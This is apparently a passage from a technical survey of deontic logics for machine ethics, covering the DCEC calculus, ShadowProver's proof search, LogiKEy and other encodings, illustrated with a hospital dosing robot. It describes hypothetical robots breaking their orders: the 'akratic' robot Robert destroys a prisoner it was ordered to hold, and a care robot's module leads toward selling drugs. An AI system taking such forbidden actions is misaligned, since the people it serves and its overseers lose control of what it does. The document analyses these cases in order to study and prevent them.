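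11. Dose (from 10, by I4)

At nine, the robot perceives that it gives the dose at noon. It therefore knows this, so the statement is true. The weak step is line 6, where I13 treats a plan as something the robot has perceived. The steps from perception to knowledge and from knowledge to fact are useful elsewhere. For example, *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems* (2017) includes them in a model of what people in a room know, without using the deontic part of the calculus.

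Under the version of I13 in the older calculus DCEC∗, an agent that intends at time *t* to act at *t*′ perceives the act as happening at *t*, when it forms the intention. One could then prove that the robot gives the dose at nine, three hours early. The newer schema puts the act at the right time, but lets the robot perceive an act that has not happened yet. The two schemas agree only when an agent forms its intention at the moment of acting.

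The older derivation also lacks a rule to connect I14 to I13. The old I14 attributes the intention to robot∗, the robot as it thinks of itself, while the old I13 starts from an intention of the robot.

### When the robot does not act

Suppose the robot's battery runs out at ten to twelve and it never operates the dispenser. We add ¬Dose to the theory, but ¬Dose contradicts line 11, so we can now prove anything, including that the robot may switch off the ventilator.

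The same steps can also give a false explanation of the failure. Suppose we know that the robot had the duty, believed that the doctor had prescribed the dose, and did not give the dose. Assuming that the robot believed it had the duty leads to the contradiction, so we can infer that it did not believe this. We would reach this conclusion even if the robot did believe it had the duty and failed only because its battery was flat. In general, DCEC implies that anyone who has a duty to perform an act, and believes both that they have the duty and that its condition is met, will perform the act.

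DCEC's developers acknowledge part of the problem. *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (2017) notes in a parenthesis that I13 ignores agents that could fail to carry out their intentions, and *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (2018) and *Tentacular Artificial Intelligence, and the Architecture Thereof, Introduced* (2018) repeat the remark. The remark is accurate, but the restriction excludes many of the cases that a theory of robot ethics is meant to cover, including every dose missed because of a mechanical fault.

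Bello, Licato and Bringsjord, in *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots*, use a more careful rule. An agent that intends an action at some time performs it then, unless it is already performing a different one. In their example, a virus takes control of a robot whenever it intends to help a wounded comrade and makes it attack the comrade instead, so the intention to help has no effect. Their background theory also infers from the attack that the robot intended harm. The robot therefore appears to have intended both help and harm, which they call an absurdity. To avoid this, they have the robot check whether its own intention caused what it perceives itself doing, and shut itself down if not.

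This exception would not cover the flat battery, because a robot without power is not performing a different action. The exception also has no effect while the older rule I13, which has no exceptions, is in force. Bello and colleagues still list I13 among the rules of the calculus.

### When duties compete

Suppose two patients are each due a dose at noon and the robot can reach only one. If it believes it has both duties, the derivation above proves that it gives both doses, which contradicts its inability to do so. The remark about agents that might fail does not help much, since no agent could carry out both intentions.

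RAIR Lab describes a simulation of a similar case. A robot has to give health packs to injured soldiers, but there are two soldiers and only one pack. The robot recognises the dilemma and first looks for a creative solution, such as dividing the pack. If it finds none that satisfies its obligations well enough, it forces itself to choose. The lab contrasts this with a robot built by Alan Winfield and colleagues that could not decide which of two humans to save and let both die. RAIR Lab's robot does what we would want, but a program that works this way has to settle the conflict before applying schemata I14 and I13, because applying them to both duties makes the theory contradictory.

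The rule that Bello and colleagues use would work better on its own. If the robot intends to treat each soldier and treats the first, the exception applies to the second intention. The rule does not determine which soldier the robot treats, but produces no contradiction.

Prohibitions work differently. Suppose the robot believes that one ward rule requires it to alert the doctor and another forbids it. By I14, it intends to alert the doctor and also intends not to. I13 applies only to the first intention, because its premise does not allow a negation. We can therefore prove that the robot alerts the doctor, and no contradiction follows. The duty to act overrides the prohibition in every such conflict, although nobody chose this priority. The robot would provably switch off a ventilator if it believed that one rule required this and another forbade it.

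For the same reason, DCEC can consistently describe an agent that knowingly breaks a prohibition, but not one that knowingly neglects a duty to act.

### A robot that acts against its own judgement

Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2014), in *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof*, argue that a robot could suffer from a purely "intellectual" version of *akrasia*, or acting against one's own judgement of what one ought to do. Their example is a military robot that knows it ought not to execute prisoners in revenge but does so anyway.

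Their example is Robert, a small humanoid robot of the Nao type. Robots called sparkbots have knocked Robert over and damaged it in the past, and it now has a standing desire to destroy them. It has orders to hold any sparkbot it meets as a prisoner. Hold means that Robert holds the prisoner at time *t*1, Destroy means that Robert destroys the prisoner at *t*1, and *t*2 is a later time. The table applies to this case the eight conditions for akrasia that Bringsjord and Giancola reproduce in their slides, in slightly simplified notation.

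| | Condition | Formal version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robert believes it ought to hold the prisoner | B(robert, now, O(robert∗, *t*1, φ, Hold)) |
| 2 | Robert desires to destroy the prisoner | D(robert, now, Destroy) |
| 3 | Destroying the prisoner rules out holding it | Destroy → ¬Hold |
| 4 | Robert knows this | K(robert, now, Destroy → ¬Hold) |
| 5 | When Robert acts, the desire overrides the belief | I(robert, *t*1, Destroy) ∧ ¬I(robert, *t*1, Hold) |
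| 6 | Robert destroys the prisoner | Destroy |
| 7 | Robert does so because of the desire | Γ proves Destroy with the desire included, but not without it |
| 8 | Afterwards, Robert believes it ought to have held the prisoner | B(robert, *t*2, O(robert∗, *t*1, φ, Hold)) |

Some of the formulas are weaker than their English descriptions. Bringsjord and colleagues call the fifth condition humbling and admit that their notion of "overriding" is purely mechanical. The formula for that condition states only that Robert has one intention and lacks another, and omits the desire and the belief. The eighth condition is supposed to represent regret, but agents never lose a belief under the newer schema IB, so it follows from the first condition. A robot therefore counts as regretting anything it remembers having a duty not to do.

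The demonstration has two sequences. In the first, Robert catches and immobilises a sparkbot, proves that it ought not to destroy the sparkbot, and then destroys it. In the second, an ethical reasoning system connected to Robert's operating system prevents the destruction.

No one programmed Robert to take revenge. It began as a rescue robot, and its makers gave it a module for self-defence. When it later had to guard prisoners, its handlers installed a second module for that. Each module was harmless when tested alone, and the fault appeared only when both were installed. It seems plausible that a real machine could go wrong this way, whether or not "desire" is the right word for what the self-defence module contributes.

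### Ethical control beneath the modules

The remedy in the akrasia paper is to place ethical control in the robot's *substrate*, a base like an operating system, which nobody can remove or modify. *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2015) makes this a requirement for every robot. An ethical layer must sit between the sensors and motors and all the higher-level modules, and it must approve every action and, ideally, every change to the robot's software. If the ethical controls are just another module, a thief can delete them from a stolen military robot and use the rest.

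The modules can be of any kind, including neural networks, but each must come with a list of what it treats as obligatory, optional and forbidden, and a description in logic of its knowledge and abilities. The substrate combines these lists with its own and checks for contradictions. The reliability of this check depends on how accurate the descriptions are, and an accurate description of a neural network may be hard to get.

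Govindarajulu and Bringsjord illustrate the check with a care robot that has a new "deep-empathy" module. The module makes it obligatory to take care of a poor patient's needs. The robot's other information includes the following:

- The patient needs money, so taking care of the patient's needs means giving the patient money.
- To give money, the robot must have money.
- It can get money only by selling drugs or by some other legal activity, and no other legal activity is open to it.
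- Selling drugs is illegal, and the robot must not do anything illegal.

Checks on each module separately find nothing wrong, but a standard theorem prover detects an inconsistency when it checks everything together. The substrate could then reject the new module, or look for the smallest set of changes that makes the theory consistent and pass those changes back to the modules.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use SDL for this example, but it does not quite fit. In SDL, "the robot sells drugs" is consistent with "the robot ought not to sell drugs". A contradiction would require an *obligation* to sell drugs. SDL's inheritance rule would supply one only if caring for the patient logically implied selling drugs, and it doesn't, because the patient's poverty is a fact about this case. They read the rule more loosely, so that a duty also extends to whatever the required act causes. It would be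 simpler to check directly whether the theory proves that the robot does something forbidden.

In 2015 their laboratory had no access to healthcare or military robots at the operating-system level, so its ethical reasoner ran as a higher-level system that others could disconnect. They compare this to a speed limiter that a car's owner can switch off. They want engineers to formally verify the substrate, but note that very few people are trained to do this.

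### Whether the akrasia model and I14 are compatible

Robert has real orders, believes them, and believes that it has caught a sparkbot. So by I14, it intends to hold the prisoner, which contradicts the fifth condition. By I13 and the steps after it, Robert does hold the prisoner, which contradicts the third and sixth conditions together. The akrasia paper contains both the definition and the older versions of these two schemata.

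The definition doesn't require the duty to be real, or the agent to believe that the duty's condition φ is met. So DCEC can consistently describe akratic robots, but only if they act against duties they merely imagine or duties they don't think apply yet. Bringsjord and colleagues were worried about a different case.

The definition also depends only on what the robot's combined knowledge bases prove. If they are inconsistent, they prove every formula in the table. The only part of the definition that could then fail is the second half of the seventh condition, which requires that Γ without the desire does not prove the act.

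Daniel Thero, who co-wrote the paper, had distinguished two kinds of akrasia in a 2006 book. Thero (2024), in *Two Varieties of Akrasia*, calls the first kind "Greek". At the moment of action, desire makes the agent lose sight of its usual belief about what it ought to do, or wrongly think that it can do both what it wants and what it ought to do. In the second kind, "Augustinian" akrasia, the agent keeps the belief but its will fails. For example, Augustine recalled stealing pears as a boy when he knew it was wrong, and enjoying the theft because it was wrong. Thero argues that every akratic act is of exactly one kind.

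When a duty is real and the agent believes its conditions hold, the 2024 rules exclude both kinds of akrasia. I14 excludes the Augustinian kind, since an agent that still believes in its duty intends to do it. Greek akrasia could be consistent with I14 if the agent's belief lapsed for a moment, but IB does not allow beliefs to lapse. The older calculus, DCEC∗, did not have IB, so it does not rule out the Greek kind.

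Using I14 means taking a side in a long philosophical dispute. Internalists about moral judgement hold that sincerely judging that one ought to do something necessarily brings some motivation to do it, and externalists deny this. According to Thero, Socrates denied that anyone acts against *knowledge* of what is best, though he allowed that people act against a true belief. R. M. Hare held that someone who sincerely accepts "I ought to do this" also accepts the command to do it, and so does it if able. Donald Davidson thought that people do act against their better judgement. In his account, such a person judges that one action is better in light of all the reasons, but does not make the unconditional judgement that it is better, and intention is tied to that second judgement. I14 derives an intention directly from a conditional duty and a belief that its condition holds, so it assumes the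 step that the person in Davidson's account fails to take.

Most internalists would also find the DCEC rules too strong, because a person can have some motivation to keep a promise and still intend to break it. Even Hare qualifies his view with "if able", which covers the case of the flat battery, but I13 has no such qualification.

The proposal for an ethical substrate makes sense only if robots can fail to do what they believe they ought to do. If I13 and I14 were true of every robot, a correct belief about its duties would be enough to make it perform them. The two schemata are better read as a specification that engineers should try to meet. We could add to each the premise that the agent is working properly at the time, which engineers could establish for a particular robot by testing or verification. If the robot then missed a dose that it believed it had to give, we could infer that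 it was not working properly, and someone would look for a fault, such as a flat battery.

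## How ShadowProver searches for a proof

In the derivations so far, we chose each rule because we could see where it would lead. A robot needs a program that finds the derivation by itself. ShadowProver does this for DCEC by sending the first-order part of a problem to an existing theorem prover and handling the modal operators separately.

### Resolution

Many first-order provers use resolution. The prover rewrites each premise as a clause, which is a list of alternatives joined by "or". For example, "every patient whose dose is late needs a check" becomes ¬Late(*x*) ∨ Check(*x*), where *x* can be anyone. The prover then adds the negation of the goal and looks for a contradiction. Its main rule takes two clauses, one containing a statement and the other its negation, and combines the remaining parts into a new clause.

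1. ¬Late(*x*) ∨ Check(*x*) (premise)
2. Late(jones) (premise)
3. ¬Check(jones) (the negated goal)
4. ¬Late(jones) (from 1 and 3, with *x* = jones)
5. the empty clause (from 2 and 4)

The empty clause contains no alternatives, so it cannot be true. Deriving it shows that the premises contradict the negated goal, so the goal follows from the premises. Unification means finding a value, such as *x* = jones, that makes two statements match.

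ShadowProver uses SNARK, a first-order prover from the research institute SRI. *A Guide to SNARK* (Stickel, Waldinger and Chaudhri, 2000) describes it as suited to large sets of assertions. SNARK was the reasoning engine of Amphion, a NASA system that assembles software from existing components. Govindarajulu and colleagues chose it because programmers can easily extend it and it comes with theories of simple arithmetic and lists.

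### Two simpler designs

SNARK has no rules for belief or obligation. The simplest remedy is to treat "believes" and "ought" as ordinary predicates. This is fast, but it lets the prover swap names inside beliefs, which produced the contradiction about Moe and the knife.

The other simple design describes DCEC's whole proof system in first-order logic. Each DCEC formula becomes an object with a name, and the axioms specify which of these objects are provable. For example, if *x* is provable and "if *x* then *y*" is provable, then *y* is provable. In effect, SNARK runs a second prover written in first-order logic. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord accept that this design is accurate but call it "excruciatingly slow". They give no timings, but the design is slow because SNARK has to reason about the names of formulas to get results it could get by applying modus ponens directly.

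### Replacing modal formulas with letters

ShadowProver sorts formulas into three levels.

| Level | What the formula contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | only whole statements | Raining |
| 1 | predicates or quantifiers | Late(jones) |
| 2 | modal operators | B(robot, 12, Late(jones)) |

Before calling SNARK, ShadowProver replaces every modal formula with a new letter, always using the same letter for the same formula. The result is the formula's *shadow*. In the murder case, "the investigator knows that the owner of the knife is the killer" becomes *p*, and "the investigator knows that Moe is the killer" becomes *q*. SNARK receives *p*, ¬*q* and Moe = owner(knife). Because *p* and *q* contain no names, SNARK cannot replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe", and it finds no contradiction.

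Read literally, the published definition replaces too much of a formula, because it replaces every part whose level is too high. "If the robot believes that the dose is late, the light is on" contains a modal operator, so the whole sentence would become one letter and SNARK could not apply modus ponens to it. The version on the RAIR Lab's web page, *ShadowProver*, replaces only the belief, which must be what the developers intended.

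Variables cause a more serious problem. Suppose the robot believes that a dose is late for exactly the patients on a certain list. Jones is on the list and Smith is not.

1. ∀*x* (Listed(*x*) ↔ B(robot, 12, Late(*x*)))
2. Listed(jones)
3. ¬Listed(smith)

If we replace the belief with the letter *p*, the first premise becomes ∀*x* (Listed(*x*) ↔ *p*). Taking *x* to be Jones gives *p*, and taking *x* to be Smith gives ¬*p*, so SNARK would find a contradiction in an ordinary situation. We could keep track of the patient by writing *p*(*x*), but the prover could then replace one name with another inside *p*(*x*). The published sketch does not cover this case, though the code may handle it differently.

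### The search loop

SNARK alone cannot prove anything that depends on a rule for belief or obligation. When it fails, ShadowProver applies the modal rules to the premises, adds the results and tries again. In slightly simplified form, the algorithm that Govindarajulu and colleagues give is:

```
repeat
    shadow the premises Γ and the goal φ
    ask SNARK to prove the shadow of φ from the shadow of Γ
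    if SNARK finds a proof, return it
    Γ′ := Γ plus whatever the modal rules yield
    Γ′ := Γ′ plus whatever follows inside each modal context
    if Γ′ = Γ, return "fail"
    Γ := Γ′
```

The second expansion step is recursive. The program treats an agent's beliefs as a separate set of premises, derives conclusions from them, and adds those conclusions as new beliefs of that agent. If the robot has beliefs about the doctor's beliefs, the program does the same thing one level further down.

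### The jammed dispenser, round by round

Govindarajulu and colleagues present the algorithm for a small fragment of DCEC with three rules. The first is resolution, and the second is resolution inside an agent's beliefs. The third gives an agent the goal ψ, written with the operator G, if the agent believes φ and believes that it ought to do ψ given φ. Unlike I14, the third rule does not require the duty to exist, so a robot can act on a policy that the hospital has withdrawn without telling the robot.

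Suppose the robot believes at noon that the dispenser has jammed. It also believes that a jam means no dose, and that if there is no dose, it ought to alert the doctor. Its amber light is on whenever it has the goal of alerting the doctor. We want to prove that the light is on.

1. B(robot, 12, Jammed)
2. B(robot, 12, Jammed → ¬Dose)
3. B(robot, 12, O(robot, 12, ¬Dose, Alert))
4. G(robot, 12, Alert) → Light

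Let *p*, *q* and *r* be the letters for the first three premises, and *s* the letter for G(robot, 12, Alert).

| Round | SNARK receives | SNARK proves Light? | New premise | Premises after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *p*, *q*, *r*, *s* → Light | no | 5. B(robot, 12, ¬Dose) | 1–5 |
| 2 | the same, and *u* for premise 5 | no | 6. G(robot, 12, Alert) | 1–6 |
| 3 | the same, and *s* for premise 6 | yes | none | 1–6 |

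In round 1, the obligation rule cannot apply because the robot does not yet believe that there is no dose. The program derives that belief from premises 1 and 2 by reasoning inside the robot's beliefs. In round 2, the obligation rule derives the goal from premises 3 and 5. In round 3, SNARK needs only modus ponens.

The table doesn't show that the belief rule can also give premise 5 any later date. Because the fragment has no last moment, a program that added every permitted belief would never finish round 1, so a working version has to choose which beliefs to add.

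The pseudocode also returns only SNARK's last proof, which here derives Light from *s* and *s* → Light. To explain why the robot has this goal, the program must record how it derived premises 5 and 6.

### What the developers have proved about the method

Govindarajulu and colleagues leave for future work a proof that the algorithm is sound and complete relative to a core set of rules. As theoretical justification, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu offer a theorem that if a program can check each inference schema, every inference made with those schemata has a counterpart in first-order logic. This holds because first-order logic can describe the steps of any computer program. But the theorem establishes only that the counterpart exists, not that the loop above will find a proof, so it better supports the slow design that encodes the whole proof system.

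The argument that the loop is sound is simple, leaving aside the problem with variables. If SNARK's proof works for arbitrary letters, it still works when we put the modal formulas back, and every premise the loop adds comes from a rule of the calculus.

The loop as published is incomplete for DCEC because it misses some proofs that require a supposition. For example, we might have premises 2 and 3 without knowing whether the robot believes that the dispenser has jammed, and want to prove that *if* it believes this, it has the goal of alerting the doctor. In natural deduction, we would suppose that it has the belief, derive the goal as before, and then withdraw the supposition. DCEC has a rule for this, although the small fragment does not. The loop applies modal rules only to its premises, so it never makes the supposition and does not find the proof. A programmer could fix this example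 by adding the "if" part of the statement to be proved to the premises before starting. Proofs that consider several cases would need a similar addition.

### Searches that may never end

The pseudocode works only if the first-order prover reports failure whenever no proof exists. First-order logic is undecidable, so SNARK could run forever in round 1, and the loop would never reach the modal rules. Each call therefore needs a time limit, and the limit has to grow from round to round so that the search can eventually find proofs that take SNARK a long time.

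First-order logic is still *semi-decidable*, which means that a program that lists all possible proofs and checks each one will eventually find a proof of any conclusion that follows from the premises. Bringsjord and colleagues point out that some dialects of their calculi include second-order or third-order logic, which can also quantify over properties, and that second-order logic is not semi-decidable. In second-order logic, a conclusion follows if it is true in every model of the premises, and no set of checkable rules can prove all such conclusions.

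However, this result is about truth in models, which DCEC's developers reject as an account of meaning. If "follows" means "is derivable by these rules", a program can still list the proofs and check them, provided that it can check each use of a rule. But one of the developers' rules for uncertain beliefs requires that something *cannot* be proved, which in general no finite search can confirm.

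A problem that is undecidable in general can still have easy instances. In one third-order example from Bringsjord and colleagues, a trainer named David knows that any dog with a scary property is scary, and that long incisors and prominent muscles are scary properties. He perceives that Rover has both, and ShadowProver finds an argument that Rover is scary.

For harder problems, Bringsjord and colleagues rely on their fixed time limit, which they relate to Herbert Simon's idea of "satisficing", or settling for a good enough result when the best one is out of reach. In the pseudocode, "fail" means that applying the rules can produce nothing more. A timeout provides much less information than that.

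They also doubt the usual view that more expressive logics are harder to reason with. They cite Kurt Gödel's theorem that some proofs are enormously shorter in second-order logic than in first-order logic. This offers hope for fast proofs in particular cases, but a short proof can still be hard to find, because the prover also has more wrong steps to try in a richer logic. As a more practical remedy, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggested in 2017 giving the prover a library of common proof patterns.

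### Speed and the lack of benchmarks

The published run times are short. In the dinner-party example, the prover took about 0.1 milliseconds for the purely first-order part and 0.9 seconds for the part about what Robert and the host believe. No run in the three case studies from 2024 took more than three seconds on a laptop.

These problems are small. The trolley simulations take about a second each, but they use theories of fewer than 40 formulas, while the 2006 proposal envisaged background theories of up to four million. We therefore can't infer from these run times how long a robot on a real ward would wait for an answer.

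These papers do not compare ShadowProver with any other prover on a shared set of problems. In 2019, Govindarajulu and colleagues considered a direct comparison impossible because no similar system existed for DCEC, but they planned to isolate fragments of the calculus that would allow one. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu set aside QMLTP, a library of test problems for modal logics with quantifiers, because their own operators also specify an agent and a time, and because their goals are different.

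This is a weak reason to avoid the library altogether. ShadowProver accepts new inference schemata, so someone could add the rules of a standard modal logic, use a single agent and a single time, and run the problems. The results would show how well shadowing compares with other methods on problems that ShadowProver's developers did not choose, although they would not test reasoning about obligations.

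### Reading the proofs

The 2006 proposal favoured natural deduction because few people can follow resolution proofs. ShadowProver applies modal rules in the style of natural deduction but leaves the first-order steps to SNARK, a resolution prover, so part of each proof may still be hard to read.

ShadowProver's developers have connected it to HyperSlate, a program for building proofs as diagrams. Each formula has a readable label and a list of the assumptions it depends on. Arrows run from the premises to a box representing the reasoner, and from that box to the conclusion. The diagram helps an engineer see which assumptions to check, but it does not necessarily show how the conclusion follows, because a single box can represent a whole search by SNARK.

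A nurse would need the proof explained in English. In *Toward Generating Natural-Language Explanations of Modal-Logic Proofs*, Giancola, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu (2023) trained Pegasus, a language model, to summarise proofs. They wrote 30 proofs about the weather in a tiny calculus with four rules and no way to express obligations, and paired each proof with an explanation. They trained the model on 20 of these pairs and tested it on the other 10.

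By their own judgement, six of the ten summaries matched the logic of the proof, two more were logically correct but unrelated to it, and three were neither. These add up to eleven, so at least one of the figures is wrong. In one failure, the model changed an agent that wanted an umbrella *or* a rain jacket into one that wanted both. In another, the proof was about a rainbow, but the model explained that the agent believed it was sunny and raining because the agent believed it was sunny and raining.

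One of the summaries they call excellent omits the rule that rain or snow makes roads slippery. According to the summary, the agent believes that the road is slippery because it believes that it is raining or snowing. The omission is harmless here because everyone knows the rule, but a nurse who asks why a robot alerted the doctor may want to know exactly which rule it followed.

Pegasus is a small model by current standards, and a newer one would probably make far fewer mistakes. Giancola and colleagues note that nothing guarantees that the summary matches the proof, and a better model would not change that. An older method, by Amy Felty and Greg Hager, uses a fixed English template for each inference rule. It produces long explanations that include every step, and someone has to write a new template for each new rule. These drawbacks seem acceptable for checking a robot's ethical reasoning,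 perhaps with a short summary added.

### The state of the code

ShadowProver is open source. An early version was written in Lisp, according to RAIR Lab's *Computational Reasoners*. The current version is in Java and has a Python interface. A user can enter the premises that John believes he is happy and that he believes he is smiling, and ask the program to prove that he believes both. *Computational Reasoners* also lists TALOS, a second prover for DCEC∗ that uses a different first-order prover, SPASS.

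The software depends on some old components. RAIR Lab's *snark* contains a modified version of SNARK from August 2012. The installation notes for the lab's *ShadowProver* specify Java 8, released in 2014, and warn that the prover has failed on newer versions. The lab also has a planner, *Spectra*, which uses ShadowProver to work out which actions an agent can take. Spectra needs Java 17, and its instructions tell the user to build ShadowProver in the same setup, despite that warning.

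## Other ways to automate deontic reasoning

ShadowProver handles only DCEC and related calculi, so one laboratory has to make most of its improvements. Other groups mostly translate norms into a form that a widely used prover or solver accepts. The hospital robot's missed dose is a good test of these translations. As before, *d* means that the robot gives the dose, and *a* means that it alerts the doctor.

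### Obligation as a function on worlds

*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a framework for building and testing deontic logics inside higher-order logic. Higher-order logic lets quantifiers range over properties and functions as well as individual things. LogiKEy's main tool is the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof and can search for some steps itself.

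In LogiKEy, a formula is a function from worlds to true or false, which amounts to the set of worlds where the formula is true. An operator such as O takes one of these functions and returns another. For SDL, the definition is:

O*p* = λ*w*. ∀*v* (*R*(*w*, *v*) → *p*(*v*))

The symbol λ*w* means "the function that takes a world *w* and returns the following". So O*p* is true at *w* if *p* is true at every world *v* that is acceptable from *w*. For conditional obligation, Benzmüller and colleagues use Lennart Åqvist's system E, which ranks worlds as Hansson did:

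O(ψ/φ) = λ*w*. ∀*v* ((φ(*v*) ∧ ∀*u* (φ(*u*) → *v* ≥ *u*)) → ψ(*v*))

The part before the last arrow picks out the best φ-worlds, those at least as good as every φ-world. The whole definition of E takes about 30 lines of code. Benzmüller and colleagues have shown that a formula is valid in E exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic, so proving the translation in Isabelle proves that the formula is valid in E.

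The user enters norms and facts and asks a question. Sledgehammer passes the question to several automatic provers, while Nitpick searches for a small model. Benzmüller and colleagues test this on a data-protection case with the same form as the missed-dose example. A company ought to process personal data lawfully. It ought to erase any data it has processed unlawfully, but a contract obliges it to keep data it has processed lawfully. It has processed Peter's data unlawfully. In SDL, Nitpick finds no model, one prover derives a contradiction within milliseconds, and another derives an obligation to kill Mary. In E, Nitpick finds a model of the norms, and then a model in which the norms hold and there is no obligation to kill Mary.

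The model without the duty to kill Mary is much more informative than the first. E places no conditions on the ranking, so a world need not even be as good as itself. If a model's only world is of this kind, no world is best and every obligation is vacuously true. Any list of conditional obligations therefore has a model in E, even a list that both requires and forbids an act. Nitpick's consistency check exposes conflicting norms in SDL, but in E it can do so only if the programmer adds an axiom that best worlds exist.

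E also gives the wrong answer about the missed dose if the query states no condition. It contains the conditional duty O(*a*/¬*d*), but it proves O¬*a*, the duty to keep quiet, as the unconditional obligation. By the same reasoning, E proves that the company ought to keep Peter's data, though Benzmüller and colleagues do not run that query. The programmer must therefore put every settled fact into the condition before asking what ought to be done. LogiKEy also includes Carmo and Jones's logic, which has a separate operator for actual obligations that largely removes the need for this step.

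Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025) apply LogiKEy to legislation in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*. SDL was adequate for the Act's list of prohibited practices, but they used Carmo and Jones's logic for contrary-to-duty rules, such as the rule that a provider must take corrective action if it has reason to consider its high-risk system non-compliant. The provers and Nitpick handled the selected examples correctly, although the experiments left out beliefs, exceptions and most references to time.

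LogiKEy makes it easy to change the logic. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) uses LogiKEy to check language models' reasoning under several logics. But *Many Logics, One Methodology* (2026) acknowledges that users of this approach lose tools designed for the syntax of one particular logic.

### Checking Gewirth's argument

The philosopher Alan Gewirth's principle of generic consistency holds that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept that all such agents have a right to freedom and well-being. In outline, he argues that if I act for some purpose, I consider that purpose good. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose, so they are necessary goods for me, and I have a right that others not interfere with them. Since this reasoning relies only on my being an agent, every other agent has the same right.

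Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, encoded this argument in Isabelle. They combined Carmo and Jones's logic with David Kaplan's account of words such as "I", whose reference depends on who is speaking. Isabelle can check the finished proof in under a second on a laptop. To make the argument valid, however, they had to add or change several premises, including these:

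- If something is necessarily good for an agent, and it is possible, then it ought to be realised.
- Someone interferes with a state of affairs exactly when that state is no longer possible.
- If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible. (This supplements the usual "ought implies can".)

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the problems they fixed as minor, but much of the argument depends on the first premise. Gewirth wanted to derive a moral principle from non-moral premises, and this premise takes the step from "good for me" to "ought". It is plausible if "ought" means only that I would be unwise to do otherwise. But the proof later uses the same formal notion of obligation for what other people must not do to me. One benefit of formalising the argument is that a critic can now point to the exact line to reject.

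The premise about interference is also too strong for the ordinary meaning of the word. It implies that if an illness makes someone's well-being impossible, somebody has interfered with that person's well-being. Nitpick confirmed that the premises are consistent, using a model with two worlds and one individual. Because the model has only one individual, it is a rather limited test of a theory about what people owe each other.

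### Rules that give way to other rules

Defeasible deontic logic, which Guido Governatori and colleagues developed mainly for legal rules, starts from facts, rules and a ranking of the rules. A rule can list a duty followed by the duty that replaces it after a violation, with the symbol ⊗ between them. The ward's rules become:

- *r*1: ⇒ O *d* ⊗ *a*
- *r*2: *d* ⇒ O ¬*a*

The first rule means that the robot ought to give the dose and, failing that, ought to alert the doctor. The program derives O*d* from it. Since ¬*d* is a fact, the program detects a violation, moves on to the next item and derives O*a*. The second rule does not apply because the robot has not given the dose. As desired, the program derives a duty to alert the doctor but no duty to keep quiet, and it keeps the violated duty on record.

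Suppose a third rule forbids anyone to disturb a doctor who is operating. If the hospital ranks this rule above *r*1, the program derives the prohibition. If the hospital has not ranked the two rules, the program derives neither the duty to alert nor the prohibition. One conflict therefore does not make everything obligatory, but a robot that may do whatever the program does not forbid could then choose whether to alert the doctor.

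For rules without variables, the computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the rule set. The logic's main limitation is that its conclusions are simple statements such as O*a*, so it can express little about complicated duties or what anyone believes.

### Obligations as constraints

In *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025), Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues claim to resolve the standard deontic paradoxes with answer set programming. They treat an obligation as a constraint on the solver's solutions, which are sets of statements. For example, `:- not dose.` rejects every solution that does not contain "dose". The language has two kinds of negation: `not dose` means the program cannot establish "dose", and `-dose` means "dose" is definitely false.

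A constraint like this leaves no solution if the robot misses the dose. Gupta and colleagues therefore rewrite it so that a violation switches it off. Following their treatment of Chisholm's puzzle, the hospital case becomes:

```
-dose :- not dose, not -dose.
:- dose, not -alert.
:- -dose, not alert.
-dose.
```

If the solver may choose whether the robot alerts the doctor, it finds no contradiction and only one solution, in which the robot misses the dose and does the right thing by alerting the doctor.

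However, the first line no longer expresses a duty to give the dose. If its condition were true, it would make `-dose` true, which would make the condition false. The line therefore rejects only solutions that leave open whether the robot gives the dose. A *prohibition* on giving the dose, written in the same way as `dose :- not -dose, not dose.`, rejects the same solutions, so the encoding cannot distinguish a duty to give the dose from a duty not to give it. If we delete the last line, to represent the time before noon, there are two solutions: the robot gives the dose and keeps quiet, or it skips the dose and alerts the doctor. Nothing in the program favours giving the dose. Gupta and colleagues find the same two solutions for Chisholm's original story and do not treat this as a fault.

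If the robot also breaks the second duty, represented by adding `-alert.`, the program has no solution because the third line is still a strict constraint. The programmer could make a violation disable that line too, but the line would then no longer express a duty to alert.

Gupta and colleagues concede that their encoding turns "if *Q*, then *p* is obligatory" and "it is obligatory that if *Q*, then *p*" into the same constraint. SDL's difficulties with Chisholm's puzzle come largely from the choice between these two forms, so the encoding avoids the problem partly because it cannot express the difference.

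Their answers to two other puzzles are no more convincing. In the gentle murder case, their program has no solution in which Smith kills Jones brutally, so it treats a brutal killing as impossible instead of wrong. For Ross's puzzle, they consider the statement "if the letter is mailed, it is posted or burned", but write it as two rules that derive both posting *and* burning from mailing. They then reject the second rule as baseless and conclude that there is no paradox, which may be right, but their encoding does not support it.

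The method works better when exceptions have causes other than the violation. In the longest example, Jones has borrowed a car and must return it by noon. If Jones is ill and returns it at two o'clock, the solution includes a statement that he missed the deadline, and the solver, s(CASP), prints the reasons as a tree. The program compares clock times directly, so it can express "by noon" more easily than DCEC's obligation operator can. If Jones is late without a listed excuse, the program has no solution. This is acceptable for a program that checks past conduct against a set of rules, but not for a robot that must decide what to do next.

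Gupta and colleagues mention an alternative by Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter that uses *soft* constraints to rank solutions. If each violation adds a penalty instead of ruling out a solution, the robot should give the dose while it can, and otherwise alert the doctor. If it does neither, there is still a solution, with two penalties. This seems a better way to use the same software.

### Norms as inputs and outputs

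Input/output logic, by David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre, represents a norm as a pair of a condition and an output, rather than as a statement that is true or false. The simplest version derives everything that follows from the facts, collects the outputs of all norms whose conditions are met, and then derives everything that follows from those outputs.

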